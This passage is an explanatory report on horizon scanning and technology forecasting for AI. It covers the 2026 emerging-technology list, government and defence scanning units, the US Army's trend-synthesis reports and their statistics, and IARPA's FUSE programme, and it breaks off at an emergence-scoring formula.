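# Open-source horizon scanning and technology forecasting for tracking AI capabilities

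## What open-source horizon scanning is and who does it

Open-source horizon scanning is the systematic search of publicly available information for early signs of developments that may matter later. People who do it read research papers, patents, company announcements, test results and other people's forecasts, and write up what they find for decision-makers such as ministers, research funders and military planners. "Open source" is used here as intelligence analysts use it, to mean information that anyone can lawfully obtain, rather than software whose code is public. Governments have scanned for decades, on subjects from farming to quantum physics. AI is a newer subject and a harder one to scan, because a few companies do much of the leading work and decide what the public learns about it.

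### Scanning, forecasting, foresight and open-source intelligence

*Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) gives the definition of horizon scanning that the European Commission used in a study of the practice: a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". These signs can be weak signals (early, ambiguous hints of a possible change), established trends, persistent problems or "wild cards" (unlikely events with large effects). A scan may cover everything or only one field, but scanners need criteria for what to keep in both cases.

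A technology forecast is narrower than a horizon scan. It states what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by some date. Someone scanning might report that several companies are building AI systems that predict how physical scenes unfold. A forecaster might predict that by the end of 2028 such a system will steer a robot through an unfamiliar warehouse in nine trials out of ten, which anyone could check in 2029. Forecasters often extend a trend from past data. *Tools for agility* (2025), a chapter in a science policy outlook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contrasts this with scanning, which looks for things that have not yet fully materialised. Scanning therefore produces many false alarms, since many weak signals come to nothing or develop in unexpected ways, according to the OECD. Scans are also hard to evaluate, because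 an item with no date and no stated outcome can't be proved wrong.

Foresight is the broadest of these activities. Cuhls defines it as "the systematic debate of complex futures". In this debate, the people who will have to act discuss several possible futures, settle on the ones they want or fear, and work back to what they should do now. Scanning supplies material at the start of this process and can also run as a stand-alone, automated service. Cuhls thinks it is a mistake to stop at scanning, because the findings stay vague until somebody turns them into advice that a particular client can use.

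Practitioners do not distinguish very strictly between these terms. The UK Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) uses "foresight" to mean applying specific methods, including horizon scanning, and the office also uses the word as a brand name for its own projects. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) present horizon scanning as one of six technology foresight methods, alongside large language models and the Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds.

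Open-source intelligence is defined by the material analysts work from, whatever question they are trying to answer. An analyst who uses planning documents and job advertisements to establish that a company is currently building a data centre is doing open-source intelligence but not forecasting. An official who searches secret reports for emerging threats is scanning the horizon without using open sources.

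### One scan from start to finish

In June 2026 the World Economic Forum and the scientific publisher Frontiers released their yearly list of ten emerging technologies. One of the ten is "world models", AI systems that learn from several kinds of data how the physical world behaves and then predict the outcome of a scenario such as a superstorm. The steps for selecting it, and the steps that should follow, are much the same as in other scans.

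Scanners begin by choosing sources. Frontiers used academic publications and industry sources, according to its announcement, *Tech race moves from AI to factories, hospitals, and power grids* (2026). Scanners who read only journals will learn about developments in a subject like world models late, because researchers often post results on preprint servers and company websites well before a journal publishes them.

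Collecting and filtering come next, and software now does much of both. Frontiers used an AI-based workflow to screen more than 1,200 candidate technologies and published a list of ten. The workflow included what Frontiers calls cross-model validation, presumably a check of one AI model's nominations against another's. Analysts judge such a filter by its precision, the share of flagged items that prove correct, and separately by its recall, the share of true items that it flagged. Readers can judge the list's precision in a few years, at least roughly, but to judge its recall they would also need to know which important technologies the filter rejected or never saw.

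Scanners then have to combine the remaining evidence, so that a paper on world models, a product demonstration and an investment become one entry instead of three. Three news stories based on one company's press release are one piece of evidence, and a scanner who counts mentions will mistake them for a growing trend.

Experts then rated the shortlisted technologies for novelty and potential real-world impact, and an advisory council made the final review. Neither rating is a probability. The list implies a loose forecast that these technologies are the most likely to shape industry, policy and society over the next five years, but the announcement doesn't define what would count as failure for world models by the end of 2031.

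Decision-makers then get a published report on the ten technologies. On a separate platform, the World Economic Forum hosts interactive maps that track how each technology is developing across sectors. Eight of the ten technologies act directly on physical systems, and Frontiers, the publisher, takes this as evidence that competition is moving away from software. That may be right, but a panel that selects for real-world impact could favour physical technologies in any year, so the selection criteria may explain some of the apparent trend.

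Revision is the step scanners most easily neglect. Frontiers did review its earlier lists in *What happened next* (2026), and its leading example is "AI for scientific discovery", which it listed in 2024. In October of that year, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind, the company behind AlphaFold, had released predicted structures for nearly all known proteins in 2022, two years before the listing. Another of the successes, the transplant of a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, took place in March 2024, before that year's list came out in June. The review shows that the panel picked important technologies, but not that it identified them early, and a publisher reviewing its own picks has an incentive to emphasize the successful ones.

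Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2021) report in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* that the Foresight Centre, a think tank inside the Estonian parliament, revisits its old work after a certain period and compares its scenarios with what happened.

Other organisations divide the process differently. *Horizon Scanning*, from Fraunhofer ISI, the German research institute where Cuhls works, divides it into three steps: scoping (choosing where to look), scanning, and "sensemaking" (evaluating and ranking the findings). An expert group advising the European Commission drew up a longer cycle that runs from gathering intelligence through sense-making and choosing priorities to implementation. Cuhls acknowledges that no evidence links the use of this cycle to successful foresight. It describes how experienced practitioners work, and nobody has tested it against an alternative.

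### Governments, defence laboratories and international bodies

Many governments keep a small central unit for this work. The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, runs a weekly technology scan. According to the OECD, staff read general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, white papers, reports from charities and other non-governmental bodies, and selected social media channels. They add information from conferences and experts where they can, then look for patterns across the week's material. The office has also published scenarios for the future of AI. Policy Horizons Canada has a broader remit, covering all of public policy. Prítyi and colleagues found that in 2021 it had more than 40 full-time employees, making it one of the largest public foresight bodies in the world, and that it reported to a committee of deputy ministers, the country's most senior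 civil servants. They conclude that such access to senior officials helps foresight succeed. However, their evidence comes from interviews with foresight practitioners, who are unlikely to be neutral about the value of the work and whom they do not claim to be a representative sample.

Some governments rely more on quantitative indicators. Germany's research ministry has built a dashboard for internal federal use that tracks over 90 technologies in 16 areas through publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital funding. These indicators are easy to update and to compare across countries. But they measure activity, and a field can attract a lot of money and many papers without its technology improving much.

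Defence organisations scan because weapons and equipment take so long to buy that planners must guess what an opponent will have in ten or twenty years. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has built an automated filter to find emerging research in the scientific literature. NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a research network of the member states, publishes long-range reports on technology trends. The US Army has issued trend reports that combine forecasts published by others. Defence organisations can combine open sources with classified ones, so their public reports may leave out some of what their planners know.

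International bodies scan on behalf of many governments. The JRC has searched for signals in fields such as quantum technologies, space systems and solar fuels to help identify where the EU might invest. The EU institutions also run a joint scan. The European Commission's *ESPAS Horizon Scanning* describes it as a hunt for "game changers" that starts with "signs of new" sent in by a network of scanners. The OECD scans too, and advises its member countries on how to do it. Its *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out a method that first uses patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI to find weak signals. Experts then take part in exercises to work out how several risks might interact in different imagined futures.

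### The OECD's review of 129 exercises

The widest survey of this activity is the OECD working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (April 2026), which draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025. These range from the work of single government units to initiatives that span several countries, and the OECD stresses how much their practices differ. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* provided part of the groundwork. Its researchers collected and synthesised 64 technology horizon scans from the same years and helped draw up a taxonomy of the organisations that scan. They used only openly available scans, so the collection excludes any that defence ministries and companies keep private.

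The OECD picks out advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering from the exercises, with attention to what they mean for security, resilience and sustainability. It also mentions AI as a tool that scanners have begun to use for their own analysis.

On weaknesses, the OECD says that early signals are hard to interpret and that scanning needs robust standards and more international collaboration. Cuhls had complained seven years earlier that findings stay vague until someone interprets them. Better software has not obviously helped, since it delivers more signals to interpret. The lack of standards causes problems when someone tries to combine scans. Without a common way of recording sources, a reader cannot tell whether thirty teams that all name quantum computing reached that view separately or read the same journals and each other's reports.

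### AI trackers and the companies they watch

A few independent organisations track only AI, and they work quite differently from a government unit that tracks 90 technologies. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps public databases of AI models and the resources used to build them. A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, over many passes through data, to improve the outputs. Epoch AI focuses particularly on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Compute is useful to trackers because outsiders can often estimate it from the number of chips and the length of training, even when a company gives no figure.

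METR, a non-profit research group, measures what models can do. It is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR sometimes tests models by arrangement with the companies that make them, so although its published results are open source, outsiders could not always have produced them. Much other evidence about ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let anyone compare models with each other or with people.

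These trackers provide comparable numbers on AI over several years, which most emerging technologies lack. The numbers describe the models that outsiders have been able to examine. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Its developer, the company or laboratory that trained it, usually has it for a while before the public does. Until release it is an internal model, which is finished or nearly finished and available only to the developer, who may already be using it for coding and research.

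Other technologies on the 2026 list are harder to hide. A company that wants to sell a cancer vaccine has to run clinical trials, which appear in public registers years before the product reaches patients, and a lithium plant needs land and permits. University scientists publish because their careers depend on it. A developer of frontier models needs data centres, which are visible, but it can train a model, test it and use it internally without publishing a paper, filing a patent or releasing a product. It chooses what to publish with competitors, customers, investors and regulators in mind, so it may stay silent about a real advance and heavily promote a modest one. If a company had trained a far better world model in the spring of 2026 and kept it for its own use, a screen of 1,200 candidates from academic and industry sources would have found no trace of it.

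## Merging many published forecasts into one trend report

An organisation that cannot search every field itself can merge published forecasts into a trend report, which condenses many signs and forecasts into a short list of trends for decision-makers. The US Army did this for several years and described its method step by step, so readers can see where such a report gains information and where it loses some. *Emerging Science and Technology Trends: A Synthesis of Leading Forecasts* (2016) was the third annual edition. Its forecasts extend to 2045. The consulting firm FutureScout prepared it for the office that oversees Army research.

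### Choosing the reports

FutureScout searched for published forecasts and kept 32 of them: 13 from governments and international bodies, 12 from industry and seven from think tanks. They include the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, a McKinsey study of disruptive technologies and the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of global risks. Each report had to meet four conditions:

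- It had to rest on rigorous, documented research by a reputable organisation with a record of good trend analysis.
- It had to be no more than five years old.
- It had to deal with technologies that could affect the Army within 30 years.
- It had to cover a wide range of technologies, which ruled out forecasts about a single industry or field.

The first condition, a record of producing well-regarded trend analysis, does not show that an organisation's forecasts were accurate, and the Army gives no accuracy scores for any of the organisations. One of the 32 sources is a press notice in which the consultancy Gartner announced its top ten technology trends for the year. The conditions on age and breadth are reasonable for a general overview, but they make it harder to include new developments in AI, as the later editions show.

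### From 690 entries to 24 trends

Readers went through the 32 reports and recorded each discussion of a trend in a spreadsheet, with its source, page number and a quotation. This gave 690 entries, some about technology and others about the wider context, such as urbanisation or an ageing population. Many entries described the same trends in different words, so the team needed to group them and first used software to do so.

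The software first removed punctuation and "stopwords", very common words such as "the" that carry little meaning. It then turned each entry into a list of word counts. Because some words appear everywhere in a collection like this, the team weighted the counts by a statistic called tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The Army describes it in words, and a standard formula is:

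weight of word t in entry d = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in entry d, N is the number of entries, and df(t) is the number of entries that contain t. A word found in every entry gets a weight of zero, because ln(1) = 0, and rare words get high weights.

Each entry is now a list of numbers, or vector, with one number for every word in the collection. The software compared every pair of entries by cosine similarity:

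cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors word by word and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so that an entry does not look similar to everything merely because it is long. The result is 1 for two entries that use the same words in the same proportions and 0 for two that share no words.

Finally, the software grouped the entries by Ward's method. Each entry starts as its own cluster, and at every step the software merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B with centres c(A) and c(B), and with |A| and |B| entries, the cost of a merger is:

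cost(A, B) = (|A| × |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × ‖c(A) − c(B)‖²

Three invented forecasts show how this works:

- A: "Robots will deliver packages."
- B: "Robots will perform surgery."
- C: "Drones will carry parcels."

Removing the stopword "will" leaves three words in each sentence. "Robots" occurs in two of the three sentences, so its weight is ln(3/2), or 0.405. Every other word occurs in one sentence and has a weight of ln(3), or 1.099. Sentences A and B share only "robots", so the numerator of their cosine similarity is 0.405², or 0.164. Their vectors each have a squared length of 0.164 + 1.207 + 1.207 = 2.578, so the similarity is 0.164 / 2.578, or about 0.06. Without the weighting, it would be 0.33, because they share one word out of three. Sentence C shares no words with A or B, so its similarity to each is 0.

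If the vectors are first scaled to length 1, the penalty for merging two single entries is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The penalty is 0.94 for A and B and 1 for C with either of them, so the software joins A and B first, then adds C at a penalty of 1.02. An analyst who stops after one merger has one cluster that combines package delivery (A) with surgery (B) and another that contains only parcel-carrying drones (C), although A and C make almost the same forecast.

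The results make more sense with 690 longer entries, because related passages usually share several words. The Army calls its procedure latent semantic analysis, which normally includes a step that compresses the thousands of words into a smaller number of combined dimensions. "Packages" and "parcels" can then count as partly alike if they tend to occur alongside the same other words. But the Army does not list this step or give the number of dimensions, so another team could not reproduce the clusters exactly. Ward's method does not require the analyst to fix the number of clusters beforehand, which is why the Army recommends it, but somebody still has to decide where to stop merging.

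The U.S. Army explains that the software cannot handle words with several meanings (a "cell" may be part of a battery, an animal or a telephone network) and takes little account of context. Human coders adjusted the clusters until they made sense as themes, and ended up with 24 technology trends and six contextual ones. This was surely better than publishing the software's output unedited, but the list depends on judgements that the Army doesn't document. Its account of the method also includes no check on whether a second team of coders would have arrived at the same 24 technology trends.

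Grouping passages by topic also leaves contradictions between them unresolved. The 2016 edition's section on energy forecasts that global energy demand will grow by 35% over the next 30 years, while its section on scarce resources forecasts that demand will double by 2045. Its paragraph on quantum computing mentions practical applications within 5 to 15 years, but a few lines later says real-world applications might not arrive until the mid-2040s. These figures presumably came from sources with different definitions and assumptions. A reader of the originals could try to find out why the figures differ, but the merged report presents them as parts of one outlook.

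### Counting mentions

The Army calculated two figures to show how much attention each trend had received. "Concurrence" is the percentage of source reports that mention a trend. Robotics and autonomous systems ranked first, appearing in 23 of 30 reports (76.67%). The Army left two of its 32 reports out of this count because they discussed technology only in general terms, and used them only for the contextual trends. "Share" is the percentage of technology entries that belong to a trend. Robotics had 50 of 472 entries (10.59%).

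A trend can score high on one measure and low on the other. In 2016, 63.33% of the reports mentioned 3D printing, but its share was only 5.30% because most of them gave it a single entry. Energy shows the opposite pattern in the U.S. Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends* (2017). Only 28.85% of that edition's sources discussed energy, but its share of 12.43% was higher than that of advanced materials and manufacturing, which more than twice as many sources mentioned.

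Share is the less reliable of the two measures because it depends on how readers divide a text into entries. A forecaster who lists driverless cars, delivery drones and care robots separately may contribute three entries, while one who covers all three in a paragraph may contribute one. In the 2016 edition, robotics tied for first place on share with "social empowerment", a mixed category that included social media, crowdsourcing and cryptocurrencies.

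The Army suggests that consensus among the sources can help readers think about how likely a trend is to have a real effect. It adds that frequency is an imperfect measure, because experts can fall for hype and a technology that few people are watching can take off suddenly. These caveats are right but don't go far enough. Concurrence counts a report that mentions robots in passing the same as one that predicts a robot in every home, so a concurrence of 76.67% is not the probability of any outcome.

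### Thirty reports can count as three

Trend report writers read one another's reports and follow the same news, so part of the agreement among the 23 reports on robotics is repetition.

Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size. Suppose that n reports each estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For independent estimates it would be σ² / n. The number of independent reports that would give the same precision is therefore:

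effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 30 reports count as 30 / 9.7, or about 3.1, independent reports. Collecting more reports of the same kind hardly helps. At the same correlation, the 52 sources that the Army used in 2017 count as 3.2, and no number of reports could count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption chosen for illustration. At 0.1, 30 reports would count as nearly eight, and at 0.5 as about two. The formula leaves out any mistake that all the sources share, which averaging cannot reduce.

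The correlation is probably well above zero, because the Army's source lists include many reports from the same publishers. Deloitte, a consulting firm, published seven of the 52 reports used in 2017: four annual editions of its technology trends and three of its defence outlook. The World Economic Forum and the Center for Security Studies in Zurich each supplied five annual editions of a single series, and the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, supplied four. These four publishers account for 21 of the 52. An organisation that named robotics in one year is likely to name it again in the next, and each edition adds to the concurrence score.

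As the series went on, the Army drew on more reports per publisher. In 2016 it used 32 reports from 25 publishers, if Webb Media Group and the Future Today Institute, which share a website, count as one. In 2017 it used 52 reports from 27 publishers. By March 2019 it was using 48 reports from only 21 publishers, and ten of those reports were Deloitte's.

Different publishers can also repeat the same finding. In its 2016 summary of robotics, the Army cites two Oxford economists for the claim that machines could eliminate 47% of jobs. On the same page, it quotes a European Commission foresight network as saying that almost half of all jobs could be automated within 20 years. The second figure is probably the first one rounded, but readers will naturally take the two for separate evidence. Neither passage mentions that the Oxford estimate was about American jobs at high risk of automation.

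Analysts could easily correct for some of the overlap between forecasts by counting each publisher once, using only the latest edition of an annual series, and tracing every striking number to the study it came from. Forecasters who read the same newspapers would still make correlated forecasts, but the counts would stop rising whenever a consultancy publishes another edition.

### What changed between the editions

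The U.S. Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends* (2019) was the fifth report in its series. The Army changed its sources, categories and measures from one edition to the next.

| | 2016 | 2017 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reports | 32 | 52 | 48 |
| Entries extracted | 690 | 947 | 610 |
| Technology trends | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Place of AI | Spread over several trends | "Robotics, artificial intelligence (AI), and automation" | "AI, robotics, and autonomous systems" |
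| Concurrence of the robotics or AI trend | 76.67% | 73.08% | Not calculated |
| Share of the robotics or AI trend | 10.59% | 20.37% | Not calculated |
| Main addition | | Survey of 869 Army specialists | Counts of papers, patents and venture capital |

The 2016 edition has plenty about AI but does not list it as one of its 24 trends. The robotics summary describes AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to be offensive within days. Deep learning (training large networks of simulated neurons on data) appears under both robotics and analytics, and the Internet of Things section has a passage on AI. The forecasters whom the Army read had noticed AI, but the coders sorted their forecasts by application, so no figure in the report measures attention to AI itself.

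In 2017 the coders widened the robotics trend to include AI and added AI to its name, and the trend's share almost doubled. Interest in AI may well have grown between the two editions, but these numbers cannot show it. The share could have risen because the category was wider and because the coders had cut the number of categories from 24 to ten, which makes each one larger on average. Concurrence should also have risen if many more forecasters had taken up the subject, but it fell slightly.

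Cybersecurity is an even clearer case. It was a separate trend in 2016, was absent from the ten trends of 2017 and returned in 2019. No real-world change explains its absence, and the most likely cause is how the coders drew their categories. Of the 52 reports on the 2017 list, 31 were already on the 2016 list, so a trend's appearance in both editions is not independent confirmation.

In the survey added in 2017, the Army asked its own scientists, engineers and managers to rank the ten trends by the opportunity and by the risk that each would bring by 2047. They put robotics and AI first on both lists. The respondents knew the Army's needs, and the published forecasts could not supply that knowledge. However, they ranked categories that the synthesis had already fixed, so they could not point out a technology that it had missed.

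The Army did not assess the accuracy of earlier editions in any of these later ones. In 2016 it wrote that China could overtake the United States in research spending by 2021, and in 2017 it changed the date to 2026 without comment. The 2019 edition still contains conflicting forecasts of energy demand, with a projected increase of 28% by 2040 in one chapter and a doubling by 2047 in another.

### Why language models did not appear in 2019

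Language models are AI systems that learn to predict text and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce code. ChatGPT made them famous in late 2022, but much of the groundwork was public when the fifth edition came out in March 2019. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI had released its first GPT model a year later.

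The edition has a one-page "trend card" for each technology. On the AI card, the U.S. Army chose three recent developments as signs of where the field was going. These were a team of neural networks that defeated people at the video game *Dota 2*, palm-sized drones that can together move heavy objects, and modular robots that rearrange themselves. The game-playing system came from OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT a few months before. The card lists natural language processing, the general term for software that handles human language, among fields with economic potential, but it doesn't mention language models. The card on "digital reality" covers fake faces and fake videos but not machine-written text.

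Missing GPT in 2018 was forgivable, because it was one research result among many and people in the field disagreed about its importance. But the rules for choosing sources would have made it hard for even an observant team to get language models onto the list.

A five-year window is meant to keep the evidence current, but it lets old reports outnumber new ones. Of the 48 sources for 2019, nine date from 2014, 13 from 2015 and eight from 2016, so 30 came out before the transformer existed. Only seven are from 2018. If every report dated 2017 or 2018 had discussed transformers, including those published too early to do so, concurrence would have reached 18 of 48, or 37.5%. The real number was bound to be far lower, because forecasters need time to notice a result, write about it and publish. This delay matters little for a technology that matures slowly, such as solar power, but in AI a laboratory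 curiosity can become a product with hundreds of millions of users in five years.

The rule against narrow forecasts would have excluded a 2018 report devoted to machine learning, even though specialists were the people most likely to write seriously about language models at the time. The reports that passed had to cover everything from asteroid mining to water supply, which left only a few pages for AI. Language models would have received perhaps a sentence in those pages. Readers would have entered it in the database under AI, where it would have added to the score of a trend already at the top of the list without drawing anyone's attention to language models.

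In 2016, four of the 24 trends, among them education and privacy, came up so rarely that the Army left them out of its main analysis and gave each a short note. Ranking by frequency is sensible for a list of leading trends, but it will put weak signals last because few people have mentioned them yet.

The Army did use specialist sources once it had picked its trends. The 2017 chapter on AI draws on a Defense Science Board study of autonomous systems and on a survey of AI researchers. Such sources could therefore improve the description of a trend already on the list but could not add a new trend to it.

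### A forecast about Go

That survey of researchers, from Katja Grace and colleagues' paper "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", which first circulated in 2017, shows how a claim can change as it passes from one report to another. According to the U.S. Army's 2017 edition, the respondents expected a computer to take about 12 years to defeat a human master at Go, and AlphaGo did so only one year later, in March 2016. The Army concludes that the researchers' other projections may also be too slow.

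The dates look odd, because a match one year after the forecast would mean the researchers answered in about March 2015, two years before the paper appeared. Grace and colleagues seem to have run their survey in the middle of 2016, after the match, when AI researchers already knew the result. They also seem to have asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played, which is harder than winning a match. AlphaGo's win could not settle that question, because the program had learned from 30 million board positions taken from expert games, as the Army noted in 2016, and then from a vast number of games against itself.

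If that is right, the example is not evidence that the experts were too cautious, though they may have been. The sentence in the Army's report omits the survey's date and the condition about training, so a reader would have to open the paper to suspect that anything was wrong. Somebody between the questionnaire and the trend report probably shortened "beat the best players with a human amount of practice" to "beat the best players", which is an easy mistake to make.

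The 2019 edition cites the same survey but drops the sentence on Go without giving a reason. It also attributes the survey's forecast to different people. The 2017 edition said that the surveyed experts, some 350 researchers, saw a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at most job-related tasks by 2050, while the 2019 edition presents this as a projection by its own five authors.

### What a synthesis is good for

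The Army said it wanted to inform its leaders about technologies that might matter and to start a discussion about what to invest in. It wrote in each edition that nobody can predict the future in detail. Judged by these modest aims, the method has considerable merit.

Merging published forecasts is inexpensive because the sources are free or nearly so, the statistics run on an ordinary computer, and most of the expense is the time people spend reading. Without the merged report, a busy general would have 32 long reports that he won't read, rather than a better forecast. A set of one-page cards, each with a description, recent examples and likely consequences, is a decent primer on 24 subjects, and most readers will know little about at least 20 of them.

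The Army's report is also more transparent than most expert panels. It printed its selection rules, list of sources, main statistical steps and doubts about counting mentions. Readers can therefore work out that Deloitte supplied ten of the 48 reports in 2019, or that 30 of them were more than two years old. A panel of advisers who choose technologies in private may have better judgement, but outsiders cannot check it in this way.

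The 2017 edition's broad picture was reasonably good. It put robotics and AI first on its list and predicted that they would spread through almost every part of economic life within 30 years. Readers who took that seriously were better prepared than those who ignored it, but they would not have learned which kind of AI would advance first, or that it would do so within five years.

The same strengths and limits apply to newer work, such as the 64 scans that Fraunhofer ISI synthesised for the OECD's guide to scanning. Synthesis suits a guide like this, because people designing a scanning unit want to know what others look at and how they organise the work. If the collection were used as a forecast, repetition would again be a problem, since 64 scans with a correlation of 0.3 between them count as only 3.2 independent ones.

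Better software can fix some of the weaknesses. In 2019, FutureScout was already testing document embedding as a replacement for word counts. In this technique, a neural network learns to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors. A current language model would easily group robots delivering packages with drones carrying parcels. If the analyst asked, it could also flag two incompatible figures for energy demand or trace a claim about the game of Go to the original questionnaire. But it would not make the sources independent, and it might even add to the repetition, because a model trained on public text has probably absorbed many of the same trend reports. Two models that agree may do so because they were trained on the same pages.

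Better merging cannot produce a signal that is missing from the source reports. By 2019 the Army had begun to look beyond published forecasts, counting scientific papers, patents and venture capital deals for each of its ten trends. It used these counts to compare countries and institutions within trends it had already chosen. To find a new field before it appears in trend reports, analysts have to search the papers and patents directly.

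## Finding emerging research in papers and patents

Scopus, a large database of research literature, holds almost 2.9 million publications from 2018 alone, according to Klavans, Boyack and Murdick's *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020). No team can read that much, so analysts who search the literature directly use software to look for terms, groups of papers or combinations of ideas that are attracting more researchers. Several teams that build such software have published test results that show how often it is right and what it is right about.

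### The FUSE programme

From 2011 to 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). It was based on the hypothesis that new technical capabilities leave traces in public papers and patents as they emerge. IARPA wanted software that would find these traces in every field, in English and Chinese, and show analysts the evidence.

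*FUSE* (Murdick, 2010), a presentation to possible contractors, uses genetic algorithms as an example of how a field emerges. These programs search for good solutions by imitating mutation and natural selection. A few papers on the idea appeared in the 1950s and 1960s, an influential book followed in 1975, and researchers held their first international conference on it in 1985. From the 1980s on, people applied the method to share prices, microchips and airport schedules. Murdick, the FUSE programme's first manager, wanted software that would recognise such a sequence and put the field near the top of a list for analysts to check. He planned for the software to cover the whole literature every month in less than 24 hours of computing, and wanted experts to judge more than 80% of the top-ranked fields worth reviewing.

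Deciding what should count as success was hard. *ARBITER* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, 2013) describes the first tests, in which experts looked back at eight technologies in six five-year periods. They judged whether a community of researchers had formed around each technology, whether anyone had demonstrated a practical use, and whether scientists were arguing about it. The contractors then compared their software's indicators with these judgements. One of the eight was cold fusion, a useful test because it set off a burst of papers but never became a working technology.

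The programme then turned from describing the past to predicting "prominence", roughly how much a term would be in use a few years later. Klavans and colleagues, one of whom is Murdick, report that IARPA settled on a minimum standard after talking to likely users. At least 33% of the terms on a list should become prominent (precision), and the list should contain at least 50% of all the terms that do (recall). Both can be combined in the critical success index (CSI), which weather forecasters use:

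CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose that 100 terms will become prominent. A list of 150 terms that includes 50 of them has 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses. Its CSI is 50/200, or 25%, which just meets the standard. According to Klavans and colleagues, this is somewhat better than forecasters commonly achieve for extreme weather three days ahead. The 25% isn't directly comparable to Murdick's 80%, because an expert may find a field worth reviewing even if it never grows.

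### ARBITER's forecasts from patents

The defence company BAE Systems built ARBITER for FUSE. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues explain how it makes forecasts in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*. ARBITER extracts technical terms from patent text and records who used each term, when, and in what kind of sentence. The phrase "We used X for", for example, is a sign that X is mature. The team used these records to calculate more than 200 indicators, such as the number of inventors who use a term each year and the year someone first abbreviated it. They reduced most yearly series to a single number, such as its slope or its total over the last three years.

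A Bayesian network then turns the indicators into a probability. In the kind that BAE chose, each indicator depends on the term's future prominence, F, and on at most one other indicator. The probability of F, given indicators x₁, x₂ and so on, is proportional to:

P(F) × P(x₁ | F, y₁) × P(x₂ | F, y₂) × …

P(F) is the probability of F before considering the evidence. Each later factor is the probability of an indicator's value if F is true, given the value of a related indicator, y. Without y, the model would count much of the evidence twice, because a term that gains inventors usually gains patents too. A complete model contains 30 to 50 indicators.

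The team tested ARBITER by giving it patents up to a certain year and checking which terms had risen significantly in use three years later. For English patents, recall was 0.49 and precision was apparently 0.52 (the paper labels both figures as recall). For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision was 0.61.

At these rates, if 100 terms in the English patents are about to rise, an analyst will receive a list of about 94 terms, of which 49 will rise and 45 will not. The list will miss the other 51 rising terms. The Chinese list would have about 77 terms, 47 of them correct. Both lists are well above the 33% precision that the FUSE standard requires but fall just short of its 50% recall. Their CSIs, 34% and 36%, are still higher than the 25% of a list that just meets the standard. The lists would save a lot of reading, but the analyst would still have to investigate every term to find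 the ones that will rise, and could not conclude from a term's absence that nothing was happening.

BAE thinks precision was higher in Chinese because a larger share of the Chinese terms became prominent. Picking terms at random would also have been more precise in Chinese. The team doesn't say what share of terms became prominent in either language, so readers can't tell by how much ARBITER beat chance.

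ARBITER mostly predicted that rising terms would keep rising, which is sensible but not much help with weak signals. Measures of a term's past use typically had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with its later rise (1 is perfect agreement). After the team controlled for past use, the best remaining indicator, a count of phrases about practical use, had a correlation of only 0.2.

Using patents up to 2007, the system gave its highest score among ten sample terms to "RFID antenna", a part of contactless tags, and zero to "quantum computing", a term few patents had used. The zero may well have been an accurate forecast of patent vocabulary in 2010, but a research planner in 2007 would probably have been more interested in quantum computing.

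### An emergence score, worked through

Analysts without access to millions of full texts need a simpler method. Porter, Garner and colleagues, who had taken part in FUSE, offer one in *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*. They search a database for one subject, such as "big data", and extract terms from the titles and abstracts. They use ten years of records, which they divide into a three-year base period and a seven-year active period. A term has to pass tests for four qualities:

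- **Persistence:** it appears in at least three different years and in at least seven records.
- **Novelty:** it appears in fewer than 15% of the records from the base period.
- **Growth:** at least twice as many records contain it in the active period as in the base period.
- **Community:** its authors do not all come from one group that publishes together.

The growth test is weaker than it looks. The active period is more than twice as long as the base period, so a term with ten records every year passes by 70 to 30 without growing at all. The score itself has to measure growth. If n₁ to n₇ are the numbers of records that contain the term in each active year, and N₁ to N₇ are the total numbers of records, the score has three parts:

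A = (n₅ + n₆ + n₇) / (√N₅ + √N₆ + √N₇) − (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) / (√N₁ + √N₂ + √N₃)

R = 10 × [(n₆ + n₇) / (√N₆ + √N₇) − (n₄ + n₅) / (√N₄ + √N₅)]

S = 10 × (n₇/√N₇ − n₄/√N₄) / 3

Score = 2A + R + S

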